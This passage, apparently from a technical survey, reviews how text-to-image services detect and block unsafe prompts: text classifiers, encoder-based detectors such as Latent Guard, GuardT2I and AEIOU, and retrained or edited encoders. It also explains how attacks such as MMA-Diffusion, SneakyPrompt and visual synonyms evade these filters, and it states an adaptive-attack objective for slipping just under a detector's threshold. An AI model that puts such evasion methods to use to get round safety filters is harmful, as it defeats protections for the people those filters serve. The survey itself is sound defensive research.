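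Brack and colleagues identified some of the associations responsible. Some prompts named an artist whose work often includes nudity. Others described women with ordinary adjectives that the generator had apparently learned to connect with sexual pictures. A general-purpose text classifier has no basis for flagging an artist's name without information about what the generator produces from it. The users probably weren't trying to hide anything, because the service where they wrote these prompts had no prompt filter.

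Wang and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, but not all of them are plainly unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues, who compiled I2P, say that a prompt in the collection is not guaranteed to produce inappropriate content, and that one of their classifiers, Q16, tends to flag unobjectionable pictures. In *DiSCO* (2026), three people labelled pictures that eight systems had made from I2P prompts. Of the 510 pictures that none of them found uncertain, all three called 241 safe and 172 unsafe, and they disagreed on the other 97.

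Whether a moderation tool has missed a prompt also depends on the definition of "inappropriate". I2P includes shocking pictures and illegal activities, which a tool built for another purpose may not be designed to block. Over 100 of the prompts that Brack and colleagues selected concerned public figures, mostly Donald Trump. Many of the resulting pictures were harmless on their own but could have damaged the person's reputation. It would be hard to count every such prompt that a text classifier allows as an error.

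OpenAI Moderation's 2% score on the soft prompts therefore makes the tool look worse than it is. The hard prompts are a fairer test because I2P uses "hard" for prompts that mostly produce inappropriate pictures. If Wang and colleagues used the word the same way, the tool missed 94% of the prompts most likely to produce such pictures. The harmless prompts in I2P can explain only part of the low scores.

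### Summarising a prompt before checking it

An attacker can also use a language model to hide the sensitive parts of a prompt in a long, harmless-sounding story, as in the "divide-and-conquer" attack. Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024), in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tried to counter this by summarising each prompt before classifying it.

The test set contained 940 prompts, fewer than 100 of them unsafe. All the unsafe prompts and nearly half of the harmless ones had gone through the attack, so a classifier could not succeed merely by flagging every long story. The two classifiers tested were GPT-4o and a smaller model trained on part of the data. The smaller model was the same open "inappropriate text" classifier that had flagged so many safe prompts in *Adversarial Nibbler*.

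The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Classifier and text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full prompts | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, summaries by GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Trained classifier, full prompts | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
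| Trained classifier, summaries by a smaller model | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The paper reports a 31% improvement in F1, which appears to be the percentage-point rise in GPT-4o's score, from 0.49 to 0.81, after the prompts were summarised. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms on harmless stories, and recall fell. The figures fit a test set with 24 unsafe prompts, of which GPT-4o caught 23 when it read them in full and 19 when it read summaries. Its false alarms fell from about 47 to 4. A service that worried mainly about unsafe pictures might prefer to check the full prompts.

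The trained classifier gained only 0.04, which corresponds to two more unsafe prompts. Its high scores may also partly reflect differences in style, because the unsafe prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack.

### Language models as moderators

Zeng and colleagues compared a language model with simpler filters on prompts from existing attacks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded. QF-Attack adds a short string of tokens to a prompt. The last column shows MMA-Diffusion prompts from which the researchers had removed sexual keywords.

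| Filter | QF-Attack | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | MMA-Diffusion, no keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 48% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Keywords | 28% | 46% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 28% | 6% | 6% | 34% |
| Language model | 20% | 14% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

The language model did well against every attack and was by far the best filter once the keywords were gone. However, its task was to flag nonsensical strings as well as unsafe terms, so it may have blocked many prompts for being garbled rather than for what they would produce. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rates, and most of the attacks weren't designed to get past these filters. Zeng and colleagues later propose an attack that uses images instead of text, so weak results for text attacks support their argument.

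Disguised prompts are harder to detect when they are written as natural sentences. GPT-4o flagged only a little over half of the prompts that Huang and colleagues had reworded with innocent phrases for things that look similar, and some of those were poorly disguised. These results date from 2025 or earlier. Language models have improved a great deal since then and may be better at predicting what an innocent phrase would look like as an image.

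### What the wording leaves open

Even someone who understands a prompt perfectly will sometimes mispredict the picture, since the same words can produce a forbidden picture in one generator and a harmless one in another. Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked people to judge 1,500 pictures that five open models had made from openly harmful prompts, with external safety filters switched off. The pictures contained harmful content for 89.2% of the gore prompts but only 47.6% of the sexual ones. Model versions that hobbyists had retrained were especially likely to produce sexual pictures.

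A service can still refuse an explicit request for its content, whether or not the generator would have complied. It can also refuse garbled text, though this would block some prompts with typing errors or invented names. Neither rule catches the prompts in *Adversarial Nibbler* that trained raters called safe after seeing the unsafe picture. To stop those prompts by their wording alone, a service would have to block sentences that its own moderators found acceptable.

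## Detecting hidden intent inside the text encoder

A service can check the vectors that the text encoder produces from a prompt instead of judging the prompt's wording. MMA-Diffusion finds a strange string with nearly the same embedding as an explicit prompt. If that embedding leads the denoiser to a forbidden picture, it must carry some information about the forbidden subject. A program that reads the same vectors may be able to find that information, even if nobody can make sense of the string. An attacker who changes the embedding enough to escape detection also risks no longer getting the forbidden picture.

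This reasoning leaves open how hard the information is to find, and whether harmless prompts contain it too.

### Comparing a prompt with stored concepts

The simplest way to detect hidden intent inside the text encoder is to measure the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and that of each forbidden concept. This works poorly because the rest of the prompt also affects its embedding. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) adds a small trained layer on top of CLIP's text encoder. The layer receives a concept, such as "bird", and the vectors of all the prompt's tokens. It uses attention to give the most weight to tokens related to the concept, then combines the weighted vectors into one. In "a robin on a red teapot", "robin" should get a large weight and "teapot" a small one. If the combined vector is close enough to the concept's vector, the detector blocks the prompt.

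To train the layer, the team had a language model write unsafe prompts about 578 concepts and then rewrite each one without the concept. If the concept were birds, "a robin on a red teapot" might become "a spoon on a red teapot". Training pulled each unsafe prompt towards its concept and pushed the safe version away. Without the safe versions, the detector's AUROC on prompts that used synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

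The table shows accuracy on 145 further concepts, which were on the detector's list but not in its training data. Half of the prompts were safe. For the last column, text from an automated search replaced the forbidden word.

| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model reading the prompt | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
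| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Plain similarity hardly beat guessing on adversarial text, so the trained layer clearly helps. However, the language model did better than Latent Guard on this text without using the encoder. Latent Guard's main advantage there was speed, since it took about 1 millisecond per prompt and the language model took 383. The adversarial test also favored Latent Guard, because the prompts came from a search for text whose embedding would match the original prompt's in the same encoder that Latent Guard uses.

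An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining, but has to think of it first. When Liu and colleagues halved the list, accuracy fell from 79% to 60% on one older collection of prompts and from 70% to 63% on another.

### Turning an embedding back into words

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, mostly avoid this dependence on a list. Some of them had also created the MMA-Diffusion attack. They fine-tuned a language model on 10 million web captions to reproduce each caption from its embedding. They left explicit captions in the data so that the model would learn to write them, but used no adversarial prompts.

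The model returns nearly the same sentence when given an ordinary prompt, but tends to return a readable explicit one when given a garbled adversarial prompt. In a service that banned birds, "uccoisegeljaros" might come back as "birds on a branch". GuardT2I then checks the reconstruction against a list of 25 banned words, and a separate model measures its similarity to the original prompt. GuardT2I blocks the prompt if the reconstruction contains a banned word or the similarity is low. In the published examples, harmless prompts had similarities of 0.90 to 1.00 and adversarial ones 0.01 to 0.37. Moderators also get a readable explanation for each decision, which few detectors provide.

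The similarity check works almost as well alone as it does with the word list. Averaged over four collections of prompts, its AUROC was 0.946, against 0.597 for the word list alone and 0.956 for both together. So GuardT2I mainly detects that a prompt and its reconstruction differ, which can happen for innocent reasons. Yang and colleagues found that rare technical terms set off false alarms. They consider these less harmful because the image generator can hardly draw such terms anyway, but the user's prompt is still refused.

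With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, GuardT2I also flagged 19% of the safe ones on average, compared with 28% for OpenAI's text moderation tool. GuardT2I's rate varied from under 1% when the unsafe prompts came from Ring-A-Bell to 42% when they came from P4D.

### Separating prompts head by head

Latent Guard and GuardT2I both use the encoder's final output. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too late, because each layer mixes the results of its attention heads, which obscures the unsafe part of the meaning. They found that the pooled embeddings of safe and unsafe prompts overlap. For example, the embedding of a prompt about a beach scene stayed close to that of the same prompt with one explicit word added.

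They then examined the heads separately, before their outputs were mixed. The groups still overlapped in some heads, but a clear boundary appeared in others. One head distinguished violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones but did not distinguish sexual prompts from harmless ones, while another distinguished sexual prompts but not violent ones.

Their detector, AEIOU, combines all the heads. It uses only the position of the end marker, because no other position draws on the whole prompt. Let c be the vector that one head contributes there. From a set of labelled prompts, the method computes the mean of c for unsafe prompts and for safe ones, and then a direction:

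u = S⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

S is a matrix that describes how much the vectors vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot anyway. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find the direction that best separates two groups. The head's score for a new prompt p is the length of its vector along that direction:

s(p) = (c · u) / ‖u‖

The final score is the average over all L layers and H heads per layer:

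Score(p) = (1 / LH) Σ s(p)

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the average covers 144 scores. The detector blocks a prompt whose average score exceeds a threshold chosen using the training data.

Suppose the forbidden subject is birds and each head's vector has two numbers. In one head, the bird prompts have a mean of (2, 5) and the other prompts a mean of (−1, −3), a difference of (3, 8). Suppose also that S has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning the second number varies twice as much within the groups as the first. Then u = (3/1, 8/2) = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new prompt with c = (4, 2) scores (4×3 + 2×4) / 5 = 4 in this head. If it scores 0.4 in another head, where the groups overlap, its average for the two heads is 2.2. With a threshold of 1, the detector blocks the prompt.

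The explanation for why this works is less well supported than the method. The overlap appeared in a plot that reduced 768 dimensions to a few, and groups that overlap in such a plot can still be separate in the full space. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a defence based on the end marker's embedding, which suggests that the final output is still useful. But results for single layers give Wang and colleagues some support, because CLIP's middle layers were more accurate than its last ones.

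### How the detectors compare

Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 random prompts from their collection and tested it on the other 33,000 or so. The last column of the table shows how many unsafe prompts each detector caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones.

| Detector | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 16.9% |
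| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 34.9% |
| AEIOU | 98.3% | 0.85% | 98.4% |
| AEIOU, no adversarial prompts in training | 98.3% | 0.87% | 98.2% |

OpenAI's text moderation tool caught 50% at the same 1% rate, more than either older detector, so access to the encoder does not guarantee better detection.

The version in the last row was trained only on harmless captions and human-written unsafe prompts, yet it caught between 98% and 100% of the prompts from each of five attacks. This result matters most for the reasoning behind these detectors because it suggests that garbled and readable unsafe prompts affect the heads in similar ways. AEIOU takes under a millisecond per prompt, and versions for two larger encoders had similar results.

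The false-alarm rate is much less convincing. The safe prompts were the same MSCOCO captions used to compare text moderation tools, with sensitive words removed. They left out most of the innocent prompts likely to trigger false alarms, such as a request for a classical nude or a first-aid illustration. Even a small increase in the rate would matter. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were attacks, a false-alarm rate of 0.85% would produce about 8 false alarms alongside 10 correct flags, while a rate of 5% would produce about 50.

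A detector could also score well partly by telling two styles of writing apart. MSCOCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs, while many of the unsafe prompts came from I2P, a set of prompts written for an image generator. AEIOU's results on I2P suggest that it does rely partly on style. It flagged 97% of the "soft" prompts, although many of those should usually produce harmless pictures. It also needed little training. After training on only five safe and five unsafe prompts, it caught 92% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 2.8% of the safe ones.

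Even if the unsafe directions capture the style of the prompts, they must also capture something that the denoiser uses to draw unsafe content. Wang and colleagues gradually removed each head's component along the unsafe direction and generated pictures from the altered embeddings. In one series, blood on a man's face slowly turned into something like oil stains. Across 100 explicit prompts, the number of unsafe pictures fell as they removed more of the component.

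Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested the two older detectors on several image generators. They set every threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. These are the shares of unsafe prompts caught with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Prompts | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 56% | 56% | 96% |
| P4D, nudity | 56% | 48% | 96% |
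| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 52% | 85% | 100% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 55% | 25% | 100% |
| I2P, nudity | 20% | 50% | 99% |
| I2P, violence | 19% | 17% | 83% |

GuardT2I does far worse here than in its developers' tests, where its AUROC was above 0.9 for each of five kinds of unsafe content. The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of the difference, because it determines where the threshold falls. On acceptable prompts that resemble unsafe ones, GuardT2I's false-alarm rate was 32.5% and Latent Guard's was 16.4%.

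CSTI is the paper's own method, so its lead calls for some caution. It measures the denoiser instead of the text encoder. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it compares the denoiser's internal activity with and without the prompt, then decides whether to stop. Li and colleagues did not test AEIOU, so their results don't confirm or contradict AEIOU's much higher figures.

### Attacks designed to escape detection

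Most of the prompts in these tests came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for prompts that also evade it. Yang and colleagues tried this against GuardT2I by searching for prompts whose embeddings closely matched an explicit prompt's and that were also very similar to their own reconstructions.

As the researchers had expected, the goal of escaping GuardT2I conflicted with the goal of producing unsafe pictures. Giving more weight to escape raised the share of prompts that got through from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that produced an unsafe picture fell from 36% to 13%. The best balance achieved both goals for 16% of the 100 targets. Doubling the length of the search raised the highest success rate to 24%. The researchers used Stable Diffusion's output checker to identify unsafe pictures, and it may have missed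 some.

Wang and colleagues let the attacker use a copy of the text encoder and full knowledge of AEIOU. Their adapted version of MMA-Diffusion minimises

D(p, t) + λ · max(Score(p), τ − ε)

Here D measures how far the prompt's embedding is from that of the explicit target t, τ is AEIOU's threshold, ε is a small margin and λ balances the two parts. Once the score is just below the threshold, lowering it further doesn't improve the objective, so the search then works only on reducing D. An attacker can therefore avoid a block with a prompt that still scores close to the threshold.

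They also tested SneakyPrompt, an attack that uses only the prompts it submits and the results it gets back. Three people judged the pictures, and the table gives the success rates for 100 target prompts. ESD is the concept removal method that changes the denoiser.

| Defence | SneakyPrompt | Adapted MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter only | 46% | 75% |
| ESD | 5% | 10% |
| AEIOU | 0% | 28% |
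| AEIOU, retrained on successful attacks | 0% | 6% |
| AEIOU and ESD | 0% | 0% |

The 28% is hard to reconcile with a detector that catches over 98% of ordinary attack prompts. Two features of AEIOU may help explain it. AEIOU measures only the end marker, while the denoiser receives every token's vector. It also averages over all heads, so low scores in some can offset high scores in others.

Retraining on just 25 successful attack prompts, given extra weight, cut the rate to 6%. This is encouraging, but it only shows resistance to a repeat of the same method, and AdvUnlearn's results against RECORD suggest that new methods may still succeed. The zero for AEIOU and ESD together may also overstate their robustness. The search took AEIOU into account but not ESD, and attacks such as P4D, which match the denoiser's predictions, have been much more successful against ESD.

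*SafeGuider* reports a low success rate for its own adapted attack and attributes this to the same conflict between goals. It reports that editing the end marker's embedding directly got past the defence, but the edited embedding couldn't be turned back into a valid prompt. This limit protects a service that accepts only text, but not a model that people can download and run on their own embeddings.

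### Sexual associations in harmless prompts

A detector based on CLIP's associations may also find unsafe ones in innocent prompts. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, studied these associations without an image generator. They started from a picture of random noise, x, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase

cos(V(x), E(p)) + R(x)

V is CLIP's image encoder, E(p) is the embedding of the prompt, and R rewards smooth, natural-looking pictures. The result shows what kind of picture CLIP scores as a good match for the prompt.

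Stable Diffusion's output checker flagged pictures from some harmless prompts as sexual. This happened especially often with the names of female celebrities, and for one actress the checker flagged 94 of 100 pictures. Her name's text embedding was also close to those of several sexual words, so the association was already present in the text encoder. Some reconstructions for a prompt about a successful female student also showed partial nudity, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

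The likely source is the training data. OpenAI has not published the data for the original CLIP, so Kazemi and colleagues compared the model with open versions of the same size. The number of flagged pictures fell markedly in a version trained on LAION-2B, a collection of web pictures, and rose again in one trained on LAION-400M, in which other researchers had already found explicit material. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the original training data also contained sexual content. This is plausible, particularly for the celebrity names, but the evidence is indirect.

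Some of the flagged pictures may have been false alarms. The checker relies on CLIP's image encoder and could easily misclassify pictures optimised for a different version of CLIP. The prompt "A beautiful landscape" led to flagged pictures in three attempts, although the words closest to its embedding were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". The words closest to the reconstructed picture were mostly obscene insults, not descriptions of a sexual scene. This looks more like a quirk of the picture's embedding than evidence that CLIP links landscapes with sex.

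For a detector, the celebrity names are the more serious problem. If CLIP links an actress's name with sexual words, an ordinary request for her portrait may get a high score. Lowering the detector's sensitivity would reduce these false alarms but let more unsafe prompts through. AEIOU's low false-alarm rate on MSCOCO captions is weak evidence that it would handle such requests correctly, because those captions describe everyday scenes and rarely name anyone.

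### Why visual synonyms are harder to detect

The conflict that limits adapted attacks exists only if an unsafe picture requires an embedding with a recognisably unsafe meaning. Visual synonyms may not need such an embedding. If *AEGIS* is right that their resemblance to forbidden content appears only as the picture forms, an attacker can avoid the detector and still produce the unsafe picture.

In the example of a service that bans ducks, a user could submit the prompt "a painted wooden decoy on a pond". GuardT2I would probably reconstruct the prompt correctly, find no banned word and let it through. Latent Guard's training might even make it less likely to catch the prompt, because it taught the detector to push away sentences that keep the scene but lack the forbidden concept. The synonym test in *Latent Guard* doesn't show whether the detector would catch such a prompt, because it used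 words with a similar meaning, like "mallard" for "duck".

AEIOU perhaps has the best chance of catching a decoy, because it could pick up a weak association in some of the attention heads. Text-embedding defences worked well against *AEGIS*'s violent synonyms, which is some reason to expect such an association. But a threshold low enough to catch a decoy might also flag a harmless prompt for a painted boat.

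None of the papers on these three detectors tested them on visual synonyms, and neither did Li and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a filter that reads only the text, NSFW-text-classifier. MMA-Diffusion's garbled prompts got past the filter least often. Attacks that had a language model write the prompts, including Huang and colleagues' method, got through more often. This fits the argument that fluent, indirect descriptions are harder to detect, but a text classifier has no access to CLIP's visual associations, so an encoder-based detector might do better.

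Checking the picture as it forms avoids the problem in principle, if the check comes late enough. CSTI decides after 15 of 50 steps. *AEGIS* found that visual synonyms resemble harmless prompts at the start and move towards explicit ones in the intermediate steps, so an early check might miss some of them. *InGuard* (2026) combines a classifier on the text embeddings with a check of the half-finished picture, so that one can catch what the other misses. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) monitors intermediate pictures and repaints only the parts that look unsafe. It reports fewer successful attacks across a test set that included Huang and colleagues' method. Such a system can respond to a duck's head and bill when they appear, whatever the prompt called them, but only after it has started drawing the picture.

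## Changing the text encoder's output to block unsafe pictures

Instead of using a detector to refuse unsafe prompts, a service can accept every prompt and change the vectors that reach the denoiser, so that an unsafe prompt leads to a harmless picture. Some developers retrain the text encoder once, while others leave it unchanged and edit each prompt's embedding as it arrives. If a safe prompt is mistaken for an unsafe one, the user gets an altered picture instead of a refusal.

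Let E be the original encoder and E′ the changed one. For an unsafe prompt u and a harmless counterpart s, the usual aim is

E′(u) ≈ E(s) and E′(s) ≈ E(s)

Moving the embeddings of unsafe prompts blocks unsafe pictures. The embeddings of acceptable prompts need to stay in place because the denoiser learned to generate images from the original embeddings and isn't retrained. These two aims conflict when an acceptable prompt has nearly the same embedding as an unsafe one.

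### Redirecting unsafe meanings

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, took harmless captions from MSCOCO, had a language model write an unsafe version of each, and used an image generator to draw the unsafe versions. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets, each containing a safe and an unsafe caption with a picture for each. They used it to retrain CLIP's text encoder. If the forbidden subject were birds, the retrained encoder should give "a robin on a red teapot" the embedding that the original encoder gave "a spoon on a red teapot", which removes the bird but keeps the teapot.

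The training rewards a high cosine similarity between E′(u) and E(s), and between E′(s) and E(s). Other terms in the training objective match captions with pictures, much as in CLIP's own training.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe-CLIP cut the share of unsafe pictures from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU's test prompts, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, the collection of real users' prompts. The wording probably explains much of the gap. GPT-3.5 judged 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe sentences to be unsafe, compared with 13.9% of the I2P prompts. Safe-CLIP was trained on openly unsafe sentences, and it redirected new ones written by the same language model very well. It had less information to use when the wording gave no sign of what the picture would show.

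Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, move unsafe prompts much further. Their method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), pairs each unsafe prompt with the safe prompt whose embedding is least similar to it. Even these safe prompts turned out to have a slightly positive similarity to "nudity", so DES subtracts some of that direction to get the target:

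t = E(s) − α · E("nudity") / ‖E("nudity")‖

In the bird example, suppose "bird" is at (0.8, 0.6) and the least similar safe prompt, "a tax form", is at (0.6, −0.4). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so "a tax form" still points slightly towards "bird". Subtracting half of the bird vector moves the target to (0.2, −0.7). The same sum is now −0.26, so prompts about birds go to a vector that points away from "bird".

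Retraining moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts toward their targets and keeps those of safe prompts where they were. It also gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt, as a defense against attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a concept's direction from the encoder and add it to another prompt's embedding. The whole process takes about 90 seconds.

Ahn and Jung compared several retrained encoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the average success rate of published prompts from four attacks (SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D), then the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk when it searched for prompts using the defended model itself. A higher CLIP score means ordinary pictures match their prompts better.

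| Text encoder | Published attack prompts | New search with UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 95.8% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 37.3% | 77.5% | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 19.7% | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| DES | 0.5% | 18.3% | 15.4 | 25.5 |

DES blocks almost all of the published prompts, but a new search for adversarial prompts still succeeded 18% of the time. Compared with the original encoder, DES improves FID on ordinary pictures but lowers the CLIP score. The better FID doesn't show that DES left these pictures unchanged, because FID compares them with real photographs, not with the original encoder's pictures.

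The team trained DES only on readable sentences, but DES also worked on garbled ones. The attack prompts' embeddings had a positive similarity to "nudity" in the original encoder and a negative one after retraining. This is good evidence that garbled and plain unsafe prompts share a region of the embedding space, as expected, since the attacks work by matching embeddings.

### Sending every unsafe prompt to a cat

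*Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same target, "A photo of a cute cat", for all unsafe prompts. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. Here the trigger is an unsafe meaning, and the result is a picture of a cat.

An encoder trained this way could easily learn to react to certain words instead of a prompt's meaning. To prevent this, the team added pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels. For example, a request for a sign forbidding nude running should produce a sign, even though it shares words with a request for nude runners. The team also created training examples by searching the embedding space for points close to known unsafe prompts.

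On the sexual prompts in I2P, Buster removed 92.1% of the pictures that NudeNet had flagged, slightly more than ESD's 88.6%. It scored 100% on prompts from 4chan, but that test seems to have included only about seven nude pictures, since the other methods' NudeNet scores on this set (14.3%, 28.6% and 42.9%) are all multiples of one seventh.

The retraining also made the encoder worse at handling ordinary words. When Zhao and colleagues paired it with CLIP's image encoder to name the objects in photographs, accuracy fell from 69.8% to between 59.8% and 65.9%, depending on the category it had been retrained to block. The CLIP score for pictures generated from MSCOCO captions fell much less, from 24.7 to 24.1.

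Nobody can mistake a substituted picture of a cat for an answer to the prompt. But an innocent user whose prompt sets off the trigger loses the whole picture, whereas Safe-CLIP is meant to keep the rest of the scene.

A retrained text encoder protects a hosted service much better than a downloaded model. Stable Diffusion's original encoder is public, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can use that one instead. Zhao and colleagues argue that their defence, unlike a separate filter, still works after someone has downloaded the model, which is too optimistic for Stable Diffusion.

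### Training the encoder against attacks

Safe-CLIP, DES and Buster learn from collections of unsafe prompts that exist before training begins. AdvUnlearn, from 2024, looks for new ones as it goes. Its training has the form

min over θ, max over p, of L(θ, p)

where θ stands for the encoder's parameters and L is high when the prompt p brings the forbidden subject back. A search looks for prompts that defeat the current encoder, training adjusts the encoder to stop them, and the cycle repeats. The encoder therefore practises on its own weaknesses.

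This explains why AdvUnlearn does so well against the established attacks, and perhaps why it is worse at ordinary pictures. Blocking every prompt that a search can find requires changing a large part of the embedding space, including parts that harmless prompts use. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, AdvUnlearn's picture left out the bathroom mentioned in a harmless prompt.

Ahn and Jung measured a 2% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against both AdvUnlearn and DES when Van Gogh's style had been removed. RECORD succeeded much more often against AdvUnlearn on the same subject, so another attack may also succeed against DES more than 2% of the time.

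### Editing embeddings at run time

SAFREE needs no retraining. It starts from a list of unsafe words and works out which directions their embeddings span, a set of directions known as a subspace. When a prompt arrives, SAFREE finds the tokens closest to this subspace and removes the part of their vectors that lies inside it. In its simplest form, this edit is

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

where h is a token's vector and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. SAFREE also adjusts the denoising.

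SafeGuider uses the end marker's embedding to decide whether a prompt is unsafe. If it is, SafeGuider removes unsafe features from the embedding, and the generator makes an image from what remains. A prompt that passes the check keeps its original embeddings.

An operator can switch such edits off or change the word list in minutes without altering the encoder itself. However, removing a fixed subspace makes sense only if unsafe meanings have enough in common to fit inside it.

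### Whether there is one unsafe direction

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested this assumption with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had a language model supply 30 words or short phrases for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence.

They first tested whether the categories share any structure. For each category, they found the few directions along which its terms vary most, then measured how much the directions of two categories overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Pairs of unsafe categories averaged 0.028. Unrelated harmless categories, such as food and animals, averaged 0.021, and related groups of dog breeds averaged 0.076. By this measure, unsafe categories such as hate and self-harm share little more structure than unrelated harmless ones.

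The next question was how many directions it takes to describe the unsafe terms. Park and colleagues used the effective rank, which is

exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction j. If two directions have half each, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4, because the smaller one hardly counts. Single categories had an effective rank of about 22, and all 210 terms together had one of 187.

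210 terms can vary in at most 209 directions, and any varied list of 210 words might come close to that limit, so the 187 may not be unusual. The study gives no figure for ordinary words. The two published values are also slightly inconsistent, because by this formula the pooled figure can exceed the sum of the seven separate ones by at most 6, which gives about 160. With either number, a handful of directions can't capture all the unsafe terms.

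A single direction in the embedding space can separate most unsafe terms from ordinary ones such as "teapot". Park and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier adds up the numbers in a term's embedding with fixed weights, which measures how far the term lies along one direction. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms that were not in its training data, and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms.

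The overlap test could not have detected this direction. Before comparing categories, the researchers centred the embeddings, which normally means subtracting each category's average from its embeddings. If all seven categories differed from ordinary words in the same way, that difference would be in the averages, so subtracting them would remove it.

The classifier made more errors on safety-adjacent terms, which are acceptable but close in meaning to unsafe ones. It flagged 27.0% of the 150 terms tested, about eight times the rate for ordinary terms. These terms covered combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife. Some errors were unavoidable because the same word was on both the unsafe and acceptable lists. "Bleeding" was listed under both self-harm and medical emergencies, and "skinning" was on both lists too. A word on its own has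 the same embedding whichever list it comes from, so distinguishing its meanings requires the rest of the prompt.

### Why narrow edits miss and broad edits damage

Suppose a service bans ducks and ostriches, and each embedding has three numbers. "Duck" is at (0.8, 0, 0.6), "ostrich" is at (0, 0.8, 0.6), and "feather duster", which is allowed, is at (0, 0.6, 0.8). An edit based on ducks sets the first number to zero. This removes what is specific to the duck but leaves the ostrich and the feather duster unchanged.

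Setting the second number to zero as well blocks the ostrich, but it also changes "feather duster" to (0, 0, 0.8), which removes its feathers. Neither edit affects a teapot at (0, 0, 1), so testing only on teapots would not reveal the damage.

Park and colleagues found both problems in the real encoder. A subspace they built from six unsafe categories captured far less of the seventh than of those six, and adding directions did not close the gap. Removing the subspace changed unsafe terms most, safety-adjacent terms less and ordinary terms least. As they removed more directions, safety-adjacent terms lost more of their original neighbours in the embedding space, and ordinary terms began to degrade too.

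### CALM's local correction

Park and colleagues' defence, CALM (Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation), specifies both which unsafe meaning to remove and what should replace it. For each category, it stores 30 pairs that match an unsafe term with a safe one, such as "vandalism" with "mural painting", "poaching" with "wildlife watching" and "theft" with "lost item".

When a prompt arrives, CALM computes for each pair

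m = cos(prompt, unsafe term) − cos(prompt, harmless term)

A positive value means the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the values within each category, giving most weight to the highest, and selects up to three categories with a positive total. If no category has a positive total, the prompt goes through unchanged.

For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe and harmless embeddings to get a direction q of length 1. It then changes only the tokens that lie on the unsafe side, and moves them the shortest distance that brings them across the boundary. Leaving out a small safety margin, the edit for one category is

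h′ = h − (q · h) q, if q · h is positive

Suppose q = (0.6, 0.8) and a token is at h = (2, 1). Then q · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the token moves to (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which is on the boundary. A token at (1, −2) has q · h = −1 and stays where it is.

The "local" in CALM's name means only that it chooses among seven directions, one for each category. This fits poorly with the finding that a single category varies along about 22 directions, though the differences between matched terms may be more uniform than the terms themselves.

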